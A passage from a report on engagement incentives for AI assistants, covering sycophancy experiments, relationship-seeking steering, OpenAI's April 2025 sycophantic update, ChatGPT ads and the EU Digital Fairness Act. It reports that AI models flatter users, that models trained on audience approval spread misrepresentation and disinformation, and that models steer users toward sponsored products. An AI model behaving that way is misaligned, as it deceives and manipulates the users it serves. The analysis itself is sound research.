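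| Experiment | What people discussed | Versions compared | Which one people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disputes in which they might be at fault | One that took their side and one that blamed them | The one that took their side |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal problems | Sycophantic, neutral and challenging | Sycophantic, chosen by 54.6% |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Money, forecasts, fairness and other decisions | Ordinary and more sycophantic | Ordinary, by a very small margin |

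The preferences are compatible if people want some affirmation but no more than ordinary assistants give. A neutral assistant that uses no validating language is colder than the products people are used to, and one that blames them is colder still. This explanation is an inference, because nobody has tested the full range of sycophancy on the same people with the same problems.

Much of the disagreement about harm also comes from differences in what the experiments compared. Cheng and colleagues had no group that decided without AI, so the sycophantic version may have made people less willing to apologize, or the critical version may have made them more willing. In an additional study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic or a neutral version. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic version did not blame the other person more,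 or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral version. This suggests that the critical version caused part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams measured different things.

The tasks also differed. An assistant can explain tax rules that a user doesn't know, so even slanted advice may contain something useful. In a quarrel between friends, it has only one friend's account. Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar effect in moral and other decisions, but their moral decisions involved such things as sharing a few dollars with a stranger. Admitting fault to a friend threatens a person's self-image much more, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm there.

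Some effects may also take longer than one conversation to appear. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues had some participants hold 12 conversations about personal matters with one version of the assistant. The researchers chose topics in which the person was considering or had done something unwise. By the end, people who used the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as they were to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

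That difference is small, and the researchers had planned to treat this measure as exploratory. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others and did not differ in emotional wellbeing. If the effect is real, competition would be unlikely to correct it, because someone who finds friends slightly less satisfying has little reason to suspect the assistant and switch to another.

### Liking and wanting

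Psychologists distinguish "liking" something (getting pleasure from it) from "wanting" it (feeling driven to seek or continue it). The two usually go together, but someone can keep opening an app they no longer much enjoy. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether liking and wanting separate when people talk to relationship-seeking AI.

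The researchers trained a "steering vector," a direction in a model's internal calculations that corresponds to seeking a relationship. If *h* is the model's internal state while it writes a reply and *v* is the vector, they changed that state to:

*h* + *λv*

The model, Llama-3.1-70B, wrote as usual at *λ* = 0, very warmly and personally at *λ* = 1, and coldly and formally at *λ* = −1. Unlike a written instruction, this adjustment was hard for participants to override by asking the model to behave differently. It also let the researchers vary relationship-seeking in even steps.

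Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of an AI, ranging from relationship-avoiding to relationship-seeking. Participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics. In the first conversation, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to four points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen. Participants found both about equally helpful throughout.

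As a measure of attachment, participants reported each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. People with relationship-seeking versions of the AI scored about six points higher on average. Their sadness also rose faster over the month, even as their sense that the AI understood them declined. By the end, they were more interested in having an AI companion in future.

At the end of the study, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of a separate group that had talked with the AI only once. But participants were not significantly more likely, on average, to say goodbye to relationship-seeking versions than to relationship-avoiding ones.

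The evidence that people came to want the AI more is weaker than the evidence that they enjoyed it less. The rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and ordinary regret at an ending might explain it. Everyone followed the same schedule, so nobody could show that they wanted the AI more by using it more. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. Some people would fall into this group just because their ratings fluctuated, so the comparison between versions of the AI is more informative. About one more person in every 23 fell into the group with relationship-seeking AI than with relationship-avoiding AI.

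Four weeks of using relationship-seeking AI did not detectably improve psychosocial health, which the researchers measured with questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. Participants felt slightly better right after talking to the friendlier versions, but this benefit shrank over time. Those who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

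As the dose increased, enjoyment, attachment and interest in future companionship all rose at first and then fell, peaking at about *λ* = 0.5. At the highest dose, people seem to have been put off by the AI's displays of emotion and claims of lived experience. Users' tastes therefore limit how far a company can profitably raise the dose. But a company that tuned its assistant for popularity would end up near the setting that produces the most attachment.

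Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model released in 2025 was equivalent to a dose of about 0.28, somewhat below the peak. This rise is compatible with the flat trend that Conlon and Schwardmann found, because an assistant can become warmer without giving more one-sided arguments. Their trend also starts in 2024, after the release of the earliest models that Kirk and colleagues scored.

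Companies often train models on ratings of single conversations, where relationship-seeking AI has its biggest advantage. Tests lasting a month would partly correct for this. They might not change a company's decision, though, because the relationship-seeking versions were still ahead after 20 conversations and people were more attached to them. If the gap had kept closing at the same rate, it would have disappeared in a little over two more weeks, but it might have leveled off instead.

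### Companions and heavy users

Fang and colleagues ran the four-week chatbot trial jointly with OpenAI, with nearly 1,000 participants. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes the trial in full. According to OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a more engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than a neutral voice or text.

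OpenAI also used software to analyze nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. The vast majority of conversations showed no signs of empathy, affection or support, and those that did were concentrated in a small group of users. This is compatible with the survey by Kirk and colleagues, in which 33% of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, because only 4% did so daily and even someone who occasionally confides in ChatGPT may mostly ask it about recipes or spreadsheets. If a small group is at risk, a company could protect it without losing much overall engagement, but harm to that group would hardly affect the averages the company usually watches.

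Products designed for companionship don't seem to affect the average person much in the short term either. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. After 21 days, chatting with Replika had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives, and those with a stronger desire for company were more likely to see it that way. A trial of this size could easily miss an effect as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found.

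The year-long survey in *Living with AI Companions* followed users of Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters. Those who engaged with chatbots more at follow-up spent less time with other people in person. This difference in time largely accounted for the link between chatbot engagement and lower wellbeing, though it is again unclear which caused which. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to be using them a year later, so heavy early use would look like a sign of success in a company's own data.

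Some people keep using an assistant because they can't get the help they would prefer. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, following some for months. Many worried about dependence, one-sided validation and privacy but kept using them. One had stopped therapy because of the cost, and another could not afford $200 for it; a chatbot subscription costs about $20 a month. Several didn't want to burden their friends, and one wished for a person to talk to instead of a bot. The researchers recruited people who already used chatbots this way, so their experiences may be unusual. But if people keep using a chatbot because they lack alternatives, a better-designed one might attract them, and a therapist they could afford might attract even more of them.

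### Training a model to win an audience

Companies can also discover what people respond to by training models on their preferences, without anyone deciding to flatter or mislead. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this with two small language models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote two versions each of sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. Twenty people simulated by another AI model then said which version they preferred. The researchers trained each model on the winning versions and, with one method, also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

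With that method, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model 56% of the time. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of comparisons, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the researchers told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% as the posts became slightly more popular.

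Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasion wasn't limited to the simulated audience. But most pitches were accurate, and the simulated customers never received the product. A real buyer might return the watch case and avoid the seller in future, much as Google's users learned to ignore poor ads. El and Zou show what can happen when a company trains a model on people's first reactions, before they find out whether it told the truth. Users may never learn that an assistant gave them bad advice about a friend, though they may find out quickly if its code doesn't run.

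### What a longer experiment would have to measure

None of these experiments let people choose between real assistants over several months and then measured how their lives had gone. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment decided after sending three messages to each version, and those in Conlon and Schwardmann's decided after chats of about three minutes. The trials that lasted for weeks assigned each participant a version. People did not pay for the assistant they preferred in any of the comparisons of different styles.

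A better test would give people free access to one of two real assistants that differ only in how sycophantic or relationship-seeking they are. After three months, everyone would try both and then pay for the one they wanted to keep. If people who had used the less flattering assistant were more willing to pay for it than people who had not, experience would be helping the market reward it. The researchers would then follow both groups for a year and measure outcomes such as friendships, course results and job changes. They could also ask participants' friends and partners, who may notice changes that the participants don't.

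Such a test would need about 6,300 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. Only 37% of the Character.AI users in the year-long survey answered the second questionnaire, and at the same dropout rate the test would have to start with about 17,000 people in each group. Companies also replace their models often, so the difference in style would have to stay the same from one model to the next. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run the test on a tiny fraction of them, but outside researchers would probably need its cooperation.

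## How AI companies have behaved under competition

OpenAI tests new versions of ChatGPT on some users before releasing them to everyone. Since April 2025, it has had to choose more than once between what users liked and what its staff thought was good for them. More is publicly known about OpenAI than about other AI companies because it has explained some of its mistakes in public and its employees have talked to reporters. A company's statements are good evidence of its policy, but only its decisions and outsiders' measurements of its products can show whether it follows that policy.

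### An update that won its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI was choosing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation. They report that OpenAI tested the best candidates on some users, who preferred the answers of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people, but OpenAI released it anyway on April 25.

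OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a similar account of the decision. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not measure sycophancy, so the only evidence against the update was a few expert testers' feeling that something was slightly off. OpenAI trained the model by scoring its answers with several reward signals, so that it learned to write more of whatever scored well. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

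Users quickly began mocking the new version. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and got the answer that it had potential. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after releasing it. That was too soon to know whether it was losing customers, so the company was responding to embarrassment rather than to a fall in use. The test results and the complaints may both have been accurate, since most users can mildly prefer a flattering model while a vocal minority hates it.

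After the complaints, OpenAI withdrew only the worst version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it went back to its late March update, which chief executive Sam Altman had also called too sycophantic, rather than to an older model that would have been worse at math, science and coding. The March version remained the default for months. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Those cases can't establish how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, but the people in them were in no position to put pressure on OpenAI by switching to another product.

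OpenAI changed its procedures after the episode. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over bad behavior even if users liked the model in A/B tests. Its rival Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

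ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time, and would not for almost ten more months. OpenAI was funded by subscriptions, business contracts and investors, yet it chose the version that brought people back.

### Break reminders and the return of GPT-4o

On August 4, 2025, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

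The same day, OpenAI began asking users during long sessions whether it was a good time for a break. One of the reminder's two buttons reads "Keep chatting." The reminder is on by default, whereas the main weakness of Instagram's early version was that users had to find it and turn it on. But users can dismiss OpenAI's reminder with a tap. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the reminder's effect on how long people chat. TikTok's prompt, which required a passcode, cut teenagers' use by 1.4%.

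Days later OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. It was less validating than GPT-4o and challenged delusional thinking, and psychiatrists at Stanford who compared the two found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But OpenAI removed the older models from people's accounts with no transition period (Willison 2025). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

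OpenAI gave way within days. Altman first promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers, and by August 12 OpenAI had restored it for all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. According to VentureBeat, Altman also hinted at a personality for GPT-5 that would feel warmer but be less polarizing than GPT-4o's. That is close to the moderate warmth that people enjoyed most and became most attached to in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues.

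In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the *Times*. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The goal concerned how many people visited each day, so it is consistent with OpenAI's statement about time spent. Still, the episode shows that competition worked against a change that outside experts considered an improvement. By then OpenAI was letting users choose a personality for ChatGPT, including a "friendly" one.

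On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o for good and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That share is small partly because most users had no access to the model. If the figure referred to all 800 million weekly users that Altman had reported in October, it meant about 800,000 people, or roughly 2% of the 35 million who reportedly paid for the Plus or Pro plans. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users protested again, partly over the newer model's colder personality. This time OpenAI did not promise to bring GPT-4o back, but it had already built much of what these users wanted into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

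### How ChatGPT's ads work

ChatGPT began showing ads on February 9, 2026, to adults in the United States on its free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans have no ads. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Fidji Simo, the executive who announced the plan, had earlier led the launch of ads in Facebook's news feed, according to Digiday.

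OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation and, depending on the user's settings, to past chats and past reactions to ads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the process:

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for ads that match.
2. A language model trained for the purpose reads the chat and nominates candidates.
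3. Filters remove ads that break the rules, exceed the advertiser's budget or seem unlikely to interest the user.
4. An auction determines the placement and the price, and the winning ad appears below the answer with a neutral introduction written by another model.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that the auction takes relevance into account and that the winner pays a price that depends on the runner-up's bid. In an invented example, a hotel bids $2 for a click and has a relevance of 0.5, while a campsite bids $1.50 and has a relevance of 0.8. Multiplying bid by relevance gives the hotel a score of 1.0 and the campsite 1.2, so the campsite wins. It pays $1.25, the lowest bid that would have matched the hotel's score. Advertisers with poorly matched ads have to bid more to win, much as they do in Google's auctions.

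OpenAI said in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that most ad campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. Two minutes of comparing tents may therefore earn the company more than an hour of aimless chat. If advertisers paid only for views, every additional message could earn something. Bidding for clicks and purchases weakens this link between ad revenue and time spent, but it gives OpenAI a reason to want more conversations that end near a purchase.

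OpenAI also has more ad space than advertisers have filled. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported in November 2026 on agreements to bring in more advertisers. As long as space goes unsold, extra minutes of chat add little ad revenue.

### How much the ads earn

By August 31, OpenAI's ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, up from $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI was aiming for $2.5 billion from ads by the end of the year and was on course for total annualized revenue of more than $40 billion. Ads therefore made up about 2.5% of the total, and would make up about 6% if OpenAI met its ad target and its other revenue stayed the same.

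OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, so $1 billion a year in ad revenue comes to less than $1 per user, though many see no ads. A subscriber to Go, its cheapest paid plan, pays $96 a year, about as much as ads would bring in from a hundred average users. For now, OpenAI has a much stronger financial reason to sell subscriptions than to get people to spend more time on its products.

That could change in either direction. In *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, Rijo (2026) calculates that a click on a ChatGPT ad is worth about $0.26 to advertisers if they expect the same return as from Google. One known advertiser paid $1.72, though a single account is weak evidence of the average price. But if many advertisers realize they are overpaying, OpenAI will have to accept lower prices, make its ads more persuasive or show more of them.

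Ads are already common in ChatGPT conversations about shopping. The marketing software company SE Ranking tried 50,000 commercial prompts and found ads on 25 to 30% of them, about as often as in Google's AI Mode (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*). In September, *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported that ads were becoming more common in retail conversations among American desktop users. Ads must be much less common across all conversations, because most have nothing to do with shopping.

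### What OpenAI has promised, and what outsiders can check

Before the launch, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out the principles that ads would not influence answers, advertisers would not see conversations, and OpenAI would put trust ahead of revenue. It also said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." When OpenAI announced the $1 billion milestone, it repeated the promises about answers and privacy but did not mention time spent. The omission may mean nothing, since OpenAI also said that its principles still guided it.

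OpenAI at first kept ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported in August that some health and finance companies could now advertise and that the ad rules had changed four times since March. Which conversations may carry ads is a separate matter. The advertising industry body NAI quotes a policy that keeps ads out of "emotionally reliant contexts" and conversations about mental and personal health, and OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated in November, still restrict ads in sensitive contexts.

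If OpenAI's software reliably detects the conversations that worry its critics most, the company earns no ad money directly from them. It could still gain indirectly, because someone who confides in ChatGPT every night will probably also ask it for shopping advice.

OpenAI's promise about answers is harder to verify. It runs its ads on separate models and code, which makes accidental influence less likely, but outsiders can't inspect them. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,536 answers to questions about products. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a personal preference 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini and 2% for the AI summaries in Google Search. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question.

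This means a small bias in the answers could persuade many people and be hard to spot among ordinary variation, but it doesn't show that advertisers influenced the answers. Researchers could look for such a bias by asking the same questions many times from free accounts with ads and paid accounts without them, provided both used the same model.

### Anthropic's pledge and other companies' positions

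Anthropic, by contrast, publicly pledged to show no sponsored links beside conversations with Claude and to keep advertisers from influencing its answers. It gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and surroundings, while one with ads would also have a reason to consider whether it could sell the user something. Anthropic acknowledged that more transparent ads, or ads users choose to see, might avoid some of these problems. But it argued that even ads kept separate from the answers, like ChatGPT's, would reward engagement, and that ad businesses tend to expand.

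Anthropic promoted the pledge with Super Bowl ads that ridiculed OpenAI. According to AIChief, Altman called the company "dishonest" and said it made an expensive product for "rich people." His reply has some merit, because ads help pay for free access and many users would not or could not subscribe. But Anthropic also has a free plan, which its paying customers and investors fund.

| Company | Position on making money from its AI products | Date |
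|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ads below ChatGPT's answers on the free and Go plans | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | No ads in conversations with Claude | May 2026 |
| Google | Ads in AI search results | November 2026 |
| Google | No current plans for ads in the Gemini app | January 2026 |
| Microsoft | Ads in Copilot, separate from the answers | May 2026 |
| Meta | Uses conversations with its assistant to choose ads on its other services | October 2025 |
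| xAI | Plans for ads in answers from its assistant, Grok | August 2025 |
| Replika and Nomi | Subscriptions and paid extras | March 2025 |

Google's position is less of a pledge than Anthropic's. Google said it had no current plans for ads in Gemini two days before OpenAI announced plans for ads in ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026), but it was already showing ads in AI search results. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) describes counts of these ads from November. Google can keep Gemini free of ads while search revenue covers its costs, and can add them later if ChatGPT's ads succeed.

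Anthropic has also not ruled out ads permanently, promising only to be transparent about its reasons if it needs to "revisit this approach." According to news reports in October, its draft share-offering document showed revenue of $16.3 billion and a loss of $80.7 billion. The loss may include accounting charges that have little to do with running Claude, but future shareholders may still ask why the company leaves ad revenue to its rivals.

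A chatbot without ads may still use third-party advertising services. *Tracking Conversations*, a measurement study from April 2026, found such services on 12 of 20 chatbots. Some companies may use them only to measure their own marketing.

Companion apps that make money without ads still have an incentive to hold people's attention. Replika and Nomi sell subscriptions that give their chatbots longer memories, along with extras such as AI "selfies," according to Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*. Their income depends on customers' attachment to the chatbots. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts.

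### Pressures toward useful work

Most of OpenAI's revenue comes from subscriptions, business services and fees for use of its models. Subscriptions don't directly reward extra hours of use, but they bring in money from people who keep paying out of habit or forget to cancel, as well as from people who value the product. Business customers probably give OpenAI better incentives, because an employer paying for working software can test it, compare its cost with a rival's and move the next project elsewhere. Fees based on the amount of text a model processes give the seller a reason to favor long-winded models, but a customer who tracks the cost of each finished task will notice the extra expense.

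Agents, which carry out tasks for users, depend even less on holding users' attention. OpenAI says its agent can book a doctor's appointment or summarize an inbox while the user is not in the app. The user can tell whether the appointment was booked, and is not watching a screen where ads could be shown.

However, advertisers gain more from influencing an agent that chooses what to buy than from having a user view an ad. Wu and colleagues gently instructed 23 leading models to favor a sponsor, and most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which revisits that study, reports that users of 12 models could counter this steering by briefly asking for the answer as a table. But people who delegate a whole purchase may never see the options. OpenAI says it does not steer answers this way, and Anthropic says that users, not advertisers, should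 initiate any purchase that Claude makes.

Changing assistants is also much easier than leaving a social network, because users don't need their friends to move too. The Code Orange shows that OpenAI feels this competitive pressure, but in that case the pressure was to make its chatbot friendlier. Easy switching makes companies compete on what users notice, such as tone, speed and correct code, but gives them little reason to improve effects that take a year to appear.

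### Pressures toward attachment

Return visits are a better target than time spent, since a useful assistant should bring people back, but flattery can also increase return visits, as it did with HH. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy, which should catch the same fault if it recurs. It would need other tests to detect dependence or the loss of skills that people stop practicing.

Stored memories make it harder to switch AI assistants. An assistant that knows a user's job, allergies and unfinished projects gives better answers, and a user who switches has to explain all of it to the new one. OpenAI has found that memory can worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, and it may also use past chats to select ads. Memory is a large part of what people pay for in companion apps, and customers who buy longer memory get a better companion but also have more reason to stay.

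The share of ChatGPT requests related to work fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. These figures come from *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026), which analyzes OpenAI's data on a million consumer messages a month. About three-quarters of requests on the free plan and 57.6% on Go, the plans with ads, were unrelated to work.

The data exclude business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, so some work may have moved to those products. ChatGPT has also grown so much that the number of work requests may have risen even as their share fell. Most personal requests are harmless. The largest topic is practical guidance, and someone who asks how to fix a tap soon finds out whether the advice worked. The shift toward personal use matters more for advice about a marriage or a career, where people can't easily check the answer and being agreed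 with feels helpful.

### Whether users have switched

AI companies don't seem to have published figures on how many people switched assistants because of ads, flattery or distrust. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, links the model's return to people cancelling their plans, but the headline gives no number, and some may have come back once OpenAI restored the model. The customers who cancelled did so because the product had become less flattering.

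ChatGPT kept growing after both the sycophantic update and the introduction of ads. It had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 and 800 million that October. It had passed a billion by August 2026, six months after the first ads, and reached 1.2 billion by October, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). It's unclear from these totals whether ChatGPT would have grown faster without the flattery or the ads, and many of its users live in countries where ads arrived late or not at all.

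In March 2026 OpenAI said that ads had not affected its measures of trust and that few people dismissed the ads. It didn't explain how it measures trust, and the ads had been running for only about six weeks. Pandora's listeners took far longer to react fully. OpenAI could measure the effect of ads better by keeping a random group of free users without them for a year or more, as Facebook does. It could then publish how often users in each group returned and how many had moved to another assistant.

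## What regulation can add, and what past rules achieved

OpenAI can choose whether to run such a test and whether to publish the results. A law could require both, but published results would do little for someone who already knows that chatting late at night makes them sleep less and does it anyway. Markets can fail users in several ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| What goes wrong | Remedy | What an AI company would have to do |
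|---|---|---|
| Users can't see long-term effects | Published measurements and independent audits | Follow a random sample of users for a year and give auditors the results |
| Present bias | Protective defaults and off switches | Keep streaks, unprompted messages and suggested follow-ups off until a user turns them on |
| Any company that holds back alone loses users to its rivals | One limit for all of them | Keep claims of feelings and pleas to stay below a common ceiling |
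| Leaving is costly | Portability | Export chats and memories in a form that a rival can import |
| Ads reward hours of use | Taxes or restrictions on ads | Pay tax on ad income, or keep ads out of emotional conversations |

Warnings alone are weak, because participants in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues predicted their own habits quite well and still didn't act on those predictions. Audits are more useful where nobody outside the company knows what a product does to people, and the company may already have the data. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that TikTok made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. An auditor could use that comparison to check whether the changes worked. But the control group included Chase Nasca,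 a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A law that required long tests would also need a rule for ending them early.

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a suitable time limit on each service stops rivals from making their services addictive. But a one-hour limit on an AI assistant would also interrupt a student halfway through an essay. A limit on relationship-seeking behavior would be more targeted. A regulator could score models for this trait, as Kirk and colleagues did, and require every company to stay below a certain score. Companies would then train their models to pass, but the models might still foster dependence in ways the score doesn't measure.

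Letting users transfer an assistant's memories to another assistant would make it easier to leave a bad one. But people also leave assistants for being too cold, so easier switching could have increased the pressure behind OpenAI's Code Orange.

A tax on advertising has a similar weakness. In the invented example from the theory section, an ad-funded company earns $6 a month from a design that takes 20 hours of a user's time and $3 from a better one that takes 10. A 50% tax leaves it with $3 and $1.50, so it still earns more from the worse design. The tax helps only if it pushes the company toward another source of income. In the simulation by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, Facebook earned about the same from advertising as from subscriptions, so a small tax might be enough to make it switch to subscriptions, but that would leave users worse off. Taxing only the income from a user's hours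 beyond the first ten would directly reduce the reward for longer use, but tax authorities would need to know how long each person spent on each service.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The EU is considering several of these remedies. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. The directive predates the attention economy and subscription-based digital services. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions. If they adopt the regulation, companies will have 12 months to comply after it enters into force.

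Article 17, on addictive design, would require services to let adults switch off features that the company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The article lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions, so it would cover at least some of what chatbots do. The Commission could add features later without Parliament having to pass a new law.

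According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the proposal also defines continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision." Consumer law has mostly dealt with tricks that make people buy things. Under this definition, a company could break the law by manipulating someone into watching another hour of free videos. Another article of the proposal forbids companies from using design to get around the new obligations.

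Critics object mainly that users would have to find the switch. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, writes that the Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal works for European Digital Rights, which campaigns for stricter rules. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted these features off by default. This figure is a weak guide to public opinion because it leaves out those who opposed any action, and people who answer such consultations usually care about the subject already.

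Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, replied that many adults like some of these features, such as streaks for exercising or learning a language. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens in Parliament, expects the result to be another "stupid cookie banner" on every website (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*).

Earlier evidence suggests that the switch's wording and placement will matter a lot. Clearly explained controls changed how people used Timko and Adena's news app, while hardly any teenagers turned on the break reminders in Instagram's settings. Virkkunen has said the switch must be "very visible." A default of "off" would preserve the same choice, since users who love their streaks could turn them back on. But it would cost companies far more, which is presumably why they lobbied against it.

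Free trials could no longer turn into paid subscriptions unless the customer actively agreed. Companies would have to send reminders before renewals and let people cancel online in a few clicks. Einav and colleagues estimated that inertia roughly doubles subscription revenue, so these rules could cost some sellers a lot of money. The rules would also cover monthly subscriptions to AI assistants that customers have stopped using.

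The proposal includes rules for AI agents that act on people's behalf, but Sibony and colleagues say the protection these rules offer needs more study. Its general ban on manipulative interfaces covers every company with an online interface. The ban would presumably apply to an agent that steers a customer toward a sponsor's expensive flight, but a regulator would have to show that the steering was likely to deceive or manipulate people. Advertisers could not use sensitive data, such as health data, to target adults, but personalized advertising would otherwise remain legal.

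The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue for widespread violations. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, roughly OpenAI's annual rate, the maximum fine would be $2.4 billion, more than twice the annual rate of ChatGPT's ad revenue in August.

The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year (about €30 per EU resident), including the value of lost time. The estimate covers the whole package, including fake stock warnings and video-game purchases, so it doesn't show the benefit of an off switch for autoplay. The consumer organization BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) puts the financial harm from unfair online practices at €7.9 billion or more, but doesn't estimate how much of it a law would prevent.

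The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok all opposed the idea, telling the Commission that existing law already deals with these harms. Their argument has some merit for the largest social networks, which the Commission is already pursuing under another law.

### The KIDS Act

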